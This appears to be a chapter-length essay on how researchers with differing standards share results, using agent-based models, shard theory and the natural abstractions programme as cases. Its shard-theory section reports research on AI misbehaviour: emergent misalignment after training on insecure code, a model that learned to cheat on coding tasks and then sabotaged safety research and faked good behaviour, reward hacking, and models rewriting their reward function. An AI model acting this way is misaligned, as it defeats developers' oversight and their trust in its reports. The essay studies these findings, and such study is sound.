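The baseline community has 30 researchers. In each round, a researcher changes one component of her approach and keeps the change if it raises her score. She then adopts the best approach her neighbours have shared if she prefers it to her own. Under *partial sharing*, researchers share only the approach they currently use. Under *total sharing*, they also share the one they have just tried, even if they rejected it. The network is either complete or a ring.

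In their simulation, Michelini and Osorio measure success as the average score researchers give their own approaches after 150 rounds, when most communities have stopped changing. They take this measure from Chang, who counts an inquiry as successful if a scientist finds a theory that meets her own standards.

### Two researchers who start from the same approach

Michelini and Osorio explain the dynamics with a smaller example, in which three choices give eight approaches. Two researchers, here called Jack and Ivy, both start at 000. The scores below are invented, but they produce the paths that Michelini and Osorio describe.

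| Approach | Jack's score | Ivy's score |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 010 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 001 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 110 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 011 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 111 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Jack can move from 000 to 100, 010 or 001. Only 010 raises his score, so he moves there. Changing any one digit of 010 would lower his score, so he stops. Ivy rejects 010, but she can improve by moving to 100 or 001. From either one, she moves to 101 and then to 111, where she stops. If Jack and Ivy tell each other which approach they use, neither will switch, because each gives the other's choice a score of only 0.2.

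But Jack may still know something that Ivy could use. Suppose he had started at 011. He might have tried 111 first, rejected it because his score fell from 0.6 to 0.2, and then moved to 010. Under partial sharing, Ivy would hear only about 010. Under total sharing, she would also hear about 111 and adopt it at once. Michelini and Osorio call this *proxy serendipity*, because one researcher makes a lucky discovery for another. Ivy would have reached 111 without help in this small example, but with 1,024 approaches she could easily get stuck at one that no single change improves, far from the approach she would like best.

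The network matters for a similar reason. When researchers have different standards, a missing link can stop a good idea from ever reaching someone who would adopt it. Suppose Jack and Ivy have no direct link, but both are linked to Kim, who also dislikes 111. Kim hears about it from Jack but doesn't adopt it, so she never passes it on to Ivy. If all three had the same standards, Kim would adopt any approach that Ivy would want and pass it on, so the missing link would only delay it.

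### When diverse communities do better

In the simulations, uniform communities did better in the long run in a ring than in a complete network, much like those in Zollman's models. Sharing rejected approaches made almost no difference, since an approach that one member rejected was no use to the others.

Diverse communities needed the opposite arrangement, a complete network with total sharing. Under those conditions, they did better than any uniform community once d reached a threshold, which was about 0.3 in the baseline. With fewer links or only partial sharing, they explored many approaches but made poor use of what they found.

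Diverse communities gain their advantage through exploration. Researchers with the same standards get stuck on the same approaches, but Ivy may be able to improve an approach that Jack cannot improve by a single change. This advantage takes time to appear, and uniform communities were well ahead for roughly the first 30 or 40 rounds. Their results also varied more, because a uniform community that happened to start among poor approaches tended to stay there. Harder problems, with a higher K, hurt uniform communities more than they hurt diverse communities with good communication.

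At a coefficient of 0.3, two researchers picked at random differ on only about 20 per cent of items, or an average of two of an approach's ten components, because researchers in the same camp give a controversial item the same score. Researchers who differ this little can often use each other's discoveries. The number of camps also matters. At d = 0.3, a uniform community in a ring still did better when each controversial item had only two possible scores, but the diverse community did better when there were up to ten.

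The model makes communication easy. With total sharing in a complete network, each of the 30 researchers may receive 58 approaches per round, and she immediately knows how good each one is by her own standards. Real researchers would need months to assess an unfamiliar approach, and they might misunderstand it. Michelini and Osorio acknowledge leaving out both this effort and the misunderstandings.

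They also point out that scientists have little reason to publish approaches they have rejected, because doing so brings them little credit, even though everyone would benefit if all scientists did it. They suggest rewarding scientists for contributing to other people's successes. This seems sensible, but somebody would have to trace a success back to a colleague's rejected idea.

### Scoring everyone by one standard

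Michelini and Osorio then changed how they measured success, but not how the researchers behaved. They picked one researcher from each community at random, treated her standards as correct, and scored everyone's approach by them. On this measure, diverse communities never did better than uniform ones, and on average, more diverse communities did worse.

This is consistent with the earlier result. The simulation picks the researcher with the correct standards at random, so on average she is as satisfied as any other member of her community. In a sufficiently diverse community with open communication, she therefore finds a better approach, by the correct standards, than she would have found among people who all shared them. The community's average falls because many of her colleagues adopt approaches that suit their own mistaken standards.

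A diverse community may therefore find a better answer than a uniform one would have, but be unable to identify it. This is a small problem if each researcher can act on her own answer, as Liebig and Baeyer could, but a serious one if everybody depends on the same choice, as they might with a method for aligning powerful AI systems.

### When size decides the winner

In Michelini and Osorio's model, researchers gain nothing from using the same approach as their colleagues. In practice, a researcher with many like-minded colleagues has more potential collaborators, more conferences to attend and more readers interested in her results. De Langhe and Greiff (2010) built their model around this benefit in *Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour*.

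By a standard they mean the shared assumptions that tell researchers which problems matter, how to solve them and what counts as a solution. They compare standards in science to those in technology. A new operating system may be excellent, but most people already own devices that run Windows, and programmers write software for Windows because most people use it. Switching standards is also hard for a scientist, who has to learn new techniques and get to know a new community.

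They use this comparison to criticise Kitcher, who relied on competition for credit to spread scientists across different methods. Scientists can compete for the same prize only if they agree on what deserves it. Those who share a standard may be rivals for a prize, but they all want the standard to attract more followers, because that makes the prize bigger.

The model has several clusters of work, one for each standard. Every round, each researcher contributes to the cluster with the highest value of

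preference + c × relative size.

A researcher's preference for each cluster is a random number between 0 and 1. A cluster's relative size is its share of all contributions, with recent ones counting more. The parameter c is the weight researchers give to relative size.

Suppose a researcher's preference is 0.7 for cluster A and 0.5 for cluster B, and A has 30 per cent of the contributions while B has 60 per cent. If c is 0.5, A scores 0.7 + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.85 and B scores 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.8, so she works on A. If c is 1, A scores 1.0 and B scores 1.1, so she works on B, even though she likes it less. Her contribution makes B larger, and therefore more attractive to everyone in the next round.

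If c is 0, researchers follow their own preferences and the clusters stay about equal in size. As c increases, the largest cluster takes a growing share. If c is 1 or more, all researchers eventually join one cluster and stay there. Nobody leaves because a cluster with all the contributions is worth at least 1 even to a researcher whose preference for it is zero, while a rival with no contributions is worth at most 1 to any researcher.

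De Langhe and Greiff measured how long this lock-in takes with 500 researchers, five clusters and c = 1. It took 66 rounds on average when preferences were fixed. In other runs, researchers became more attached to a cluster each time they contributed to it, as people do when they invest in a set of skills. Lock-in then took about 390 to 520 rounds, depending on the strength of the effect, so the smaller clusters lasted much longer but still disappeared.

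De Langhe and Greiff deliberately left the quality of a cluster's work out of the formula, because each standard defines quality differently and including it would have meant favoring one standard. The cluster that happens to start with a small lead usually wins. A historian of such a community would see the same pattern as in transient diversity: several schools of thought, a long period of competition and then a consensus. But the consensus is no evidence that the best school won, because the researchers never compared the schools' results.

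The model leaves out merit, so merit could hardly decide its outcome, and the result cannot show that real sciences work this way. Merit could also affect the outcome through researchers' preferences. If most researchers could recognise the better cluster and preferred it from the start, it would probably begin with a lead and win. The lesson is that size can decide which cluster wins if researchers benefit from having company and have no common way to compare merit.

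Consensus need not be permanent either. When De Langhe and Greiff let researchers die and replaced them with new ones, a dominant cluster could lose its position as long as c was below 1. In one run with c at 0.75, the largest cluster attracted more than 40 per cent of researchers at about round 100 and later declined. At 1 or above, even replacing every researcher made no difference. De Langhe and Greiff recommend making it easier to move between standards, for instance by teaching students about more than one school of thought.

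The two simulations produce conflicting results about how different standards affect a research community. Michelini and Osorio conclude that herding is no longer a problem, because researchers with different standards rarely adopt the same approach. De Langhe and Greiff find that everyone may end up in one cluster. The results differ because researchers benefit from sharing an approach with others only in De Langhe and Greiff's model. That model is probably closer to a field where jobs and funding depend on belonging to a large school.

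### What economists found about differing preferences

Economists have studied a milder form of the problem, in which people want different things but are learning about the same world.

Bala and Goyal's theorem about equal payoffs depends on shared preferences, so it does not apply if Ann and Bob want different things. In a later paper, *Conformism and diversity under social learning* (Bala and Goyal, 2001), they studied competing technologies with unknown payoffs. They found that whether a society settles on one technology depends crucially on how much people's preferences differ and on who interacts with whom. The working version, Goyal and Bala (1998), reports that a society settles on one technology if all information is public, but that two can coexist if people belong to groups that interact mostly among themselves. A lasting split between two schools is therefore weak evidence that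 they have different standards, because they may just rarely talk to each other.

Differing preferences can also make other people's choices impossible to interpret. In *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, Smith and Sørensen (2000) studied people who choose one after another and see only their predecessors' choices. When preferences differ, the community can reach a state called *confounded learning*, in which nobody can learn anything decisive from past choices and people with the same preferences keep splitting between two actions forever.

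Suppose one of two research fields, X and Y, has easy problems and the other has hard ones, but nobody is sure which is which. Half of all researchers want easy problems and half want hard ones. Each has a private hint about which field is easy, which is right 70 per cent of the time, and acts on it. If X is the easy field, then out of 100 researchers, 35 who want easy problems and 15 who want hard ones will choose X. If X is the hard field, 15 who want easy problems and 35 who want hard ones will choose it. In both cases 50 researchers choose X, so newcomers can't tell which field is easy by counting them, and the next hundred will divide in the same way.

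The example uses evenly balanced numbers for simplicity, but Smith and Sørensen describe the possibility as robust, so it does not depend on an exact balance. Researchers in the example cannot see each other's aims, much as Danenberg and Wolitzky's farmers could not see their neighbours' methods. If researchers said what they were looking for, a newcomer would know that 35 of the 50 people seeking easy problems had chosen X, and could be nearly certain that X was the easy field.

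Lobel and Sadler (2016), in *Preferences, Homophily, and Social Learning*, asked how the network affects this kind of learning. When people have few links, diverse preferences are harmful, and having neighbours with similar preferences can help a great deal. If your only source of advice has very different tastes from yours, her choices are a poor guide. In dense networks diversity becomes useful, because people with different tastes add new information where those with similar tastes would often repeat the same information. This agrees with Michelini and Osorio's finding that diverse communities need many links, although the two models work quite differently.

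Differing preferences can also keep experiments going. In *Diversity Fosters Learning in Environments with Experimentation and Social Learning*, Cunha and Monte (2023) consider people who repeatedly choose between two options and watch what the others do. Such communities often stop experimenting too early, but Cunha and Monte show that communities with diverse preferences eventually learn the truth. Presumably someone always likes the unpopular option enough to keep trying it. Zollman's communities got the same benefit from strong initial beliefs, but diverse preferences do not require anyone to be stubborn about the evidence.

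These results are more hopeful than De Langhe and Greiff's because the people in them share a question. Ivy and Jack might want different things from a drug and still both need to know how often it causes headaches. A trial that answers this is useful to both, whatever they decide to do.

### A common list of options

Models in which researchers have different standards still assume that everyone chooses from the same list of options. Michelini and Osorio's researchers disagree about how good 111 is, but they all know what it is and could adopt it. Proxy serendipity depends on this, since Jack's rejected approach helps Ivy only if she can understand and use it. De Langhe and Greiff treat the standards in their model as completely incompatible, yet each researcher can compare the sizes of the same five clusters and contribute to any of them in the next round. The list is also fixed in all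 these models, so nobody can invent a new option.

Bedessem doubts that scientists have such a list in real research. Suppose they can fight a new bacterial disease with either a vaccine or an antibiotic, and the vaccine looks less promising only because the available technique for extracting proteins from bacteria works badly. The antibiotic looks like the better of these two options, but if "improve the extraction technique" is added to the list, it may be better than both, because it would help vaccine research and other fields, such as immunology. Modellers often use "theory", "method" and "research programme" interchangeably for the things scientists choose between. Bedessem's example suggests that the best choice can depend on which of these they put on the list.

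Researchers without a common list can sometimes find individual items that both sides recognise. Lavoisier and Priestley had different names for oxygen, but Lavoisier could heat the same red powder that Priestley had heated and collect the same gas. Later researchers on photosynthesis adapted parts of older models to their own aims. In both cases, researchers found something specific in a rival's work that they could use, then judged it by their own standards.

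## What does shard theory claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

Whether alignment researchers could use each other's results in this way depends on what their frameworks claim. Shard theory, the first of the three test cases, tries to explain how a learning system, whether a person or an AI, comes to value things. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, proposed it in a series of online essays in 2022. In their view, a person's values are many separate influences on her decisions, which they call shards. Past rewards built up each shard, and it becomes active in situations like those where she received the rewards.

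The theory matters for alignment because developers also use rewards to train AI systems. On the podcast AXRP (2023), the host introduced it as a perspective that focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. If the theory is right, developers might learn to predict which values a course of training will produce and choose the training accordingly.

### How one reward strengthens one influence

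*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Turner worked, gives an example. Someone sees a friend smile, and her brain's reward centre responds. In a step called credit assignment, her brain then identifies the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to tell a joke. It strengthens those thoughts and makes similar ones more likely in similar situations. This creates a small influence on her later decisions, and further smiles can strengthen that influence.

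A toy calculation shows how the influence comes to depend on the situation. Suppose two things can affect whether Rosa tells a joke, being with her friend and being in a café. Each has a weight that starts at zero. Rosa adds up the weights of whichever are present to get a total, d, and tells a joke with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). At first this probability is 0.5 in every situation.

One evening she tells her friend a joke in a café, and he smiles. Under a simple version of the rule that developers use to train neural networks, a reward of 1 adds 1 − p to the weight of everything present, where p was the probability of what she did. The weights for the café and the friend both rise to 0.5. The next time they are in a café together, d is 1 and the probability that she tells a joke is 0.73. In a café without him it is 0.62, and on a bus among strangers it is still 0.5. If he smiled at a second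 joke in the café, the probability of a joke there with him would rise from 0.73 to 0.82.

The reward appears in the rule that changed Rosa's weights, but not in the formula she uses to decide. She can go on telling jokes without wanting reward, or even knowing that her brain has a reward system. In 2022, Turner made this point about AI, arguing that reward shapes a system's thinking like a chisel but need not become its goal. Many alignment researchers had assumed instead that a very capable system trained on rewards would try to get as much reward as possible, perhaps by seizing control of whatever issues it.

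### From reflexes to plans

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who enjoys juice. As *Shard theory is it true for humans* retells it, the baby eventually learns to grab the pouch, move around looking for it, and model where it might be. The influence begins as something like a reflex. By the end, the baby cares about juice as a thing in the world, not just about a sweet taste.

According to shard theory, adults have many shards, which mostly compete to influence a shared planning process. A shard for health might steer someone down a street without a sweet shop. The shard for sweets is then not triggered, so it is not reinforced and gradually loses influence. Shards that plan ahead should therefore tend to gain power over those that only react.

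Shard theorists also expect the order of experiences to matter a great deal, so two systems rewarded for the same things could end up with different values. Their most ambitious claim is that developers can learn to produce the values they want by choosing which situations to reward and when. This claim could easily be false even if the rest of the theory is true, because a process can follow rules and still be too sensitive to small differences for anyone to control.

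### A mouse in a maze

The best-known experiment is by Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. Turner supervised the project. The team studied a neural network with 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained to steer a mouse through mazes. In training, the network received a reward whenever the mouse reached a piece of cheese, which was always within the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze.

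When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top right instead. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the top right separated at a fork. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so always predicting the cheese would have been right that often. A statistical model that used three distances in the maze predicted the outcome correctly 82.4 per cent of the time. The situation therefore had some influence on which goal the mouse pursued.

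One of these distances was the straight line from the fork to the cheese, which mattered even after the team controlled for the length of the walk. A system designed only to reach its reward quickly would gain nothing from using the straight-line distance, since the mouse cannot walk through walls. Turner had proposed this test before the project began, reasoning that cheese that looks close should activate a cheese shard more strongly, just as a café made Rosa more likely to tell a joke.

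Mini and colleagues then examined a layer halfway through the network, which has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. In eleven of these channels, the position of the high numbers matched the position of the cheese in the maze. The team replaced the numbers in those eleven channels with the numbers the network produced for a different maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 11 per cent of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 per cent when it was in a different place.

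They could also redirect the mouse by changing one number out of 32,768. Setting a single number in one channel to 5.5 often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. On a measure of how readily the mouse took the path to a chosen square, this edit scored 0.647 on average, and changing all eleven channels scored 0.695. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either, so the network probably had other ways of tracking it.

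In another test, the team recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted the difference from its activity at every step. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese. Across 100 mazes, the median probability that it would turn towards the cheese at the fork fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding the difference instead had no effect.

### What the maze supports

The experiment is good evidence that a trained network can have several goals and that its situation affects which one it pursues. But that claim is looser than shard theory, and many machine-learning researchers already thought of networks as bundles of rules of thumb. Most of the findings were probably about equally likely on either view, so they favour neither. The exception is the finding about straight-line distance, which Turner had specifically predicted from shard theory.

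The team also wrongly expected that a fork closer to the top-right corner would make the mouse more likely to choose the cheese, because such a fork more closely resembles the situations in which the network had received rewards. With the other distances held fixed, a closer fork made the mouse less likely to choose the cheese, and the team could not fully explain why.

It is also unclear whether the eleven channels have much to do with what the network values. They may only carry the cheese's location to the rest of the network, in which case altering them could change the network's behaviour without changing what it values. This would also explain why adding the cheese signal had no effect, since the network already had that information.

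The larger gap is that Mini and colleagues studied a network after training, whereas shard theory is mainly about how rewards build values during training. They did find mostly similar patterns of behaviour in more than a dozen networks trained with cheese in regions of different sizes. This is some evidence about how training affects goals, but they did not observe a shard forming.

A later study, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, builds on this work. Its agent's channels did not specialise as the cheese channels seemed to, although adding the same amount to every number in one channel could completely redirect the agent. If networks have shards, they may not be separate parts that a researcher can find and label.

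### Values in large language models

A mouse that seeks cheese is much simpler than a system that can discuss ethics. Large language models are a harder test of shard theory, partly because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing before receiving any rewards.

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a result called emergent misalignment. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of selected questions unrelated to code. A model trained on the same kind of code did not become hostile if the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class.

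Shard theory can explain this result, but it could have explained the opposite one just as easily. If writing flawed code for an unsuspecting user draws on a general tendency to harm people, training on such code would strengthen that tendency. But because all the training took place in one narrow context, a shard theorist might instead have expected a narrow habit of writing bad code. The theory's main claims don't determine how far a new influence will spread.

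A second result fits the theory better. Later in 2025, researchers at Anthropic led by Monte MacDiarmid, who had also worked on the maze study, trained a model on coding tasks where it could earn rewards by cheating. Once it had learned to cheat, it also began to sabotage safety research and fake good behaviour. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The model was rewarded for much the same actions in both cases but acquired different values, which makes sense if rewards strengthen the thinking behind an action as well as the action. However, this interpretation was made after the fact, and the result can be explained similarly using other theories of how models generalise.

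Critics might cite *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, as evidence against shard theory's view of values as a loose collection of influences. They asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and tested whether a single scale of value could account for all the choices. Such a scale fit the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. But shard theorists also expect shards that plan ahead to take control as a system becomes more capable, which should make its choices more consistent. Shard theorists can therefore accommodate both scattered and coherent preferences, unless they say in advance how much coherence to expect at a given level of ability.

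Reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards in ways its developers did not intend, is now common, and some people think it refutes Turner's claim that trained systems do not aim for reward. Turner replies that a model that writes a program to fool a test has found a bad solution to its task, which does not show that it cares about the reward itself. As evidence, he cites an experiment in which Anthropic gave a model opportunities to rewrite its own reward function, and the model did so in well under one per cent of about 33,000 trials.

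Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, when he considered it unlikely because systems would acquire other values before they had any idea what reward was. Language models have already learned what reward is when reinforcement learning begins, and their training text includes many stories about AIs that pursue it. Training could therefore strengthen thoughts about reward like any other thoughts. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce reward-seeking spontaneously.

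### What the theory rules out

Turner's revision is reasonable, but it illustrates the most common complaint about shard theory, that it is too vague. The theory has no exact definition of a shard, and researchers have no procedure for listing the shards in a network. It also doesn't specify how much weight each shard has or how a planner combines them, so it is hard to predict what someone with a given set of shards would do.

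When a reader asked for falsifiable predictions, the reply was that shard theory is easiest to refute through its assumptions about the brain. Evidence that the brain does not learn from rewards, or that evolution built most human motives as separate, specialised modules, would count strongly against it. But the theory is compatible with almost any set of adult values, because people's histories vary so much.

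Pope and Turner do give one example of something shard theory excludes, a person who becomes timid around sunflowers. They argue that nobody is like this because no ordinary history of rewards would produce such timidity. One reader objected that sunflowers could stand for nature in general, and that a history of rewards connected with nature might make someone timid around them. Both arguments rely on an imagined history. Researchers who train a network can avoid this problem by recording every reward it receives.

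### Miller's objection from heritability

In 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller criticised shard theory using evidence that Pope and Turner had not used to build it. Pope and Turner assume that most of the brain's circuits start out more or less random and that people learn their values from experience, with the help of some crude inborn reward circuitry. Miller regards this as a version of the old idea that the mind is a blank slate.

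Miller's evidence is about heritability, the share of the differences between people that genetic differences explain. He cites a 2015 review of twin studies that covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs. The average heritability was 0.49, and growing up in the same home typically made little difference. He lists moral, religious and political values among the heritable traits, and puts the figure for political values at about 0.4. He argues that if people built their values out of their experiences, genes should matter less and families more.

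A defender of the theory can accept all of these figures. Suppose a girl is born finding company more rewarding than her brother does. They could grow up in the same home, find the same parties more or less rewarding, and end up with different values. Genes would then influence values by influencing what people find rewarding. Miller himself notes that heritability studies explain differences between people but not how a trait develops.

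This reply seems right as far as it goes, but it requires the reward circuitry to explain a lot. Inborn differences in how much people enjoy company or novelty might make some more outgoing than others. It is less obvious how they would produce inherited differences in religious belief or obedience to authority. A study that measured both what twins find rewarding and what they value could test whether differences in what they find rewarding explain the inherited differences in their values.

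Miller also disputes Turner's argument that genes cannot directly specify a fear of death. Turner had argued that the concept of death probably doesn't form in a predictable place in the brain, so genes could not attach fear to it. Miller answers that genes have no access to a finished spine either, yet they build one. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a spine grows in the same place in every embryo and a learned concept may not. But it does show that evolution can produce complicated results without a plan of the finished product.

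Like Ann and Bob, Miller and a shard theorist could agree on all the data and still disagree about how likely those data would be if shard theory were true. They could make progress by working out how inborn rewards turn into values, because they would then know what heritability the theory predicts.

*Shard theory is it true for humans* raises a related objection from psychology. It argues that the theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, the kind of learning by which a dog comes to expect food at the sound of a bell, but that the theory leaves out top-down influences on what people value. For instance, someone who reads an article about factory farming may lose her taste for bacon in an afternoon, without ever having had a bad experience eating it. A shard theorist could say that the article activated an older concern for animals, but this explanation would need independent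 evidence that the concern was already there.

Neither objection would settle whether shard theory is true of AI, since neural networks have no genes and start out more or less random. But Pope and Turner treat humans as their main example of how rewards produce values. If they are wrong about humans, they lose one of their best reasons for expecting the same process in machines.

### When a verdict could come

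For shard theorists, success means predicting from a planned course of training, at least roughly, what the system will value. Eventually they want to work backwards from values that are good for people and design training that produces them. They judge a result largely by whether it helps with this, so an elegant definition of a shard that predicted nothing would matter little to them.

Turner has also described a result that would count against his view of reward. A system trained in the ordinary way, without instructions to seek reward, would have to prefer reward without finishing its task to finishing the task without reward more than 70 per cent of the time, across a wide range of tasks. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself. This result would refute his prediction, but not the idea that rewards build context-dependent influences, since a desire for reward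 could be one of them.

Experiments on small networks could provide some answers within weeks. Researchers could train a set of networks with the cheese in different places, have shard theorists and sceptics write down their predictions, and compare these with the results. Before releasing its results, the maze team published a list of questions for outsiders to answer, so part of this practice already exists. Evidence about people will come more slowly, because nobody records the rewards in a human life.

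The most important question for alignment is whether developers can give a very capable system good values that last, and it may be the last to be answered. A system can behave well in every situation its developers thought to test and still behave badly in a new one, as the mouse did when researchers moved the cheese.

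## What does the natural abstractions programme claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

Shard theorists assume that a learning system acquires concepts, such as juice or cheese, that its values can be about. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, began the natural abstractions programme around 2020 to study where such concepts come from and whether very different minds will end up with the same ones. David Lorell now works on it with him.

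Whether AI systems share human concepts matters for alignment because people care about things like trees and other people, not the positions of particles. If a system has the same concepts, developers might be able to find them inside it and direct it towards them. It will be hard even to tell a system what we want if its concepts are very different from ours. Wentworth is more confident that the things people care about are natural concepts than that human values themselves are.

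### Three claims

In this programme, an abstraction is a summary that leaves out most of a system's detail. A gear contains a vast number of atoms, but someone predicting the rest of the gearbox needs to know only the gear's angle of rotation. Wentworth's 2021 post *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides his hypothesis into three claims.

1. *Abstractability.* For most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system.
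2. *Convergence.* A wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.
3. *Human-compatibility.* These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.

Physics gives some support to the first claim. When gas molecules collide in a box, each collision magnifies any uncertainty about how they are moving. Soon an observer can make useful predictions only from quantities that stay constant, such as total energy, the number of molecules and the volume. This is true of any observer, however intelligent, who was even slightly uncertain at the start.

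The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because there may be many equally good summaries. In a 2023 review of the programme, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner pointed out that one mind could track a gear's speed and temperature while another tracked only their product, or the speed squared times the temperature. Wentworth's hypothesis requires that minds mostly use a few distinct summaries rather than this endless range of combinations.

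As evidence for the third claim, Wentworth notes that children can learn a new word from a few examples. They could hardly do this unless they already had a short list of things the word might mean. But people with similar brains sometimes have very different concepts. Traditional Polynesian navigators judged their progress between two islands by imagining a third and following its position relative to the stars. Some Western anthropologists mistakenly thought the third island was an emergency refuge.

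Wentworth accepts that not every mind uses every natural abstraction. People on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, for example. He claims that if two people do have an intuitive concept of snow, it will be the same one, because no other natural concept is almost identical to it. The allowance for missing concepts is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since they no longer count against it.

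### Two runs of coin flips

A latent variable is something a person does not observe directly but uses to explain what she does observe. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) define the kind they expect different minds to share. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world, such as two distant regions of a gas. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions.

- *Mediation.* For anyone who knows Λ, X₁ carries no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
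- *Redundancy.* Anyone who sees only X₁ can work out Λ, and so can anyone who sees only X₂.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. It can be measured in either region, and someone who knows it learns nothing more about the molecules in one region by examining those in the other.

Few variables meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The mediation error is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once Λ is known. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about Λ that remains when only one part is known.

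Their worked example is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Carol flips it in two batches of 1,000. The bias meets the mediation condition perfectly, because if she knows that the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the first batch doesn't help her predict the second. But she can't recover the exact bias from one batch, only estimate it to within about 0.03.

Another variable is whether most of the flips in the first batch were heads. Carol can nearly always work this out from either batch. If she sees 700 heads in the second batch, she can be almost certain that the first was also mostly heads. On average, the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty, nearly all of it from coins with a bias close to one half. This variable does badly on mediation, however. If Carol knows only that the first batch was mostly heads, she expects about 750 heads in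 the second, but if she then learns that the first batch had 900 heads, she expects about 900.

Carol can compromise by rounding the bias. Coarser rounding makes the result easier to recover from one batch, but it leaves more that she can still learn about the second batch from the first. Wentworth and Lorell regard the bias of a die as a natural latent in this approximate sense.

### Why such variables should translate

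Suppose Ann and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Ann can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew his could work out hers.

They prove that Bob's variable contains Ann's if hers is natural and his meets the mediation condition. Bob's variable must then contain all the information that X₁ and X₂ share. Ann's variable is part of that shared information because it can be worked out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

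The converse also holds. Bob can use X₁ as his latent variable, because once X₁ is known, it gives no further information about X₂. He could also use X₂. If Ann wants a guarantee that covers every choice Bob might make, her variable must be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

When the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty about Ann's variable for someone who knows Bob's is at most

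ε_med + 2ε_red,

where ε_med is the mediation error of Bob's variable and ε_red is the redundancy error of Ann's. In the coin example, suppose Bob uses the bias and Ann uses whether heads won the first batch. The bound is 0 + (2 × 0.058), or about 0.12 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, so Bob's variable determines Ann's almost completely.

The theorem also covers the 100 signals that Ann and Bob read in opposite ways, since both started at even odds and so made the same predictions. For both Ann and Bob, the true hypothesis is roughly a natural latent over two batches of signals. The theorem therefore gives a translation, but it matches Ann's "B" with Bob's "A", because both names refer to whatever produces 60 per cent positives. Translation can show two people that they have found the same pattern, but not what the pattern is evidence for. If A and B are claims about something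 else, such as whether a drug is safe, Ann and Bob still disagree about it.

### What the theorem assumes

Ann and Bob must divide the world into the same two parts, and Bob's variable must explain the whole connection between those parts. A natural latent must also exist, and some pairs of observations have none. An exact natural latent exists only if some fact can be learned from either part alone and the parts are independent once that fact is known.

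The theorem also requires Ann and Bob to make exactly the same predictions about the two parts. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, another post from the programme, gives a counterexample in which nearly identical predictions don't lead to nearly equivalent latents. One reader replied that this sensitivity may be appropriate, since a single clever experiment can change how scientists divide up a system. The counterexample still limits the theorem's use, because two real minds will never make exactly the same predictions.

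Other mathematicians can check this work quickly. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published a proof that whenever a natural latent containing random noise exists, a noise-free one that is almost as good also exists. The proof relied on an earlier result about resampling, a way of constructing a new latent from an old one. About six weeks after they published the resampling result, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed them that it was wrong. Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, proved a substitute that measures the errors differently. Harwood described further attempts with Gillen to prove the noise-free result, and about a year after the faulty proof Wentworth and Lorell announced a new one. The translation theorem did not depend on the resampling result or the noise-free result.

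### Do separately trained networks converge?

The theorem gives conditions under which concepts can be translated, but it doesn't establish whether real minds have concepts that meet them. The most relevant experiments compare neural networks that different teams trained separately. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The hypothesis is based on comparisons of representations, the lists of numbers that networks compute for each input.

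In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the main comparison with 1,024 captioned pictures. They gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, and compared 204 pairs of models.

One of their measures compares each item's nearest neighbours in the two models. For each picture, it finds the ten others that the vision model represents most similarly, does the same for the captions in the language model, and counts how many of the ten match. For unrelated models, about 1 per cent would match. Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the overall pattern of similarities among all 1,024 items.

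Gröger and colleagues found that model size can inflate such scores. Wide models, which use longer lists of numbers, get higher CKA scores even when their representations are unrelated. Researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, so deeper models, which have more layers, have more chances to match by luck.

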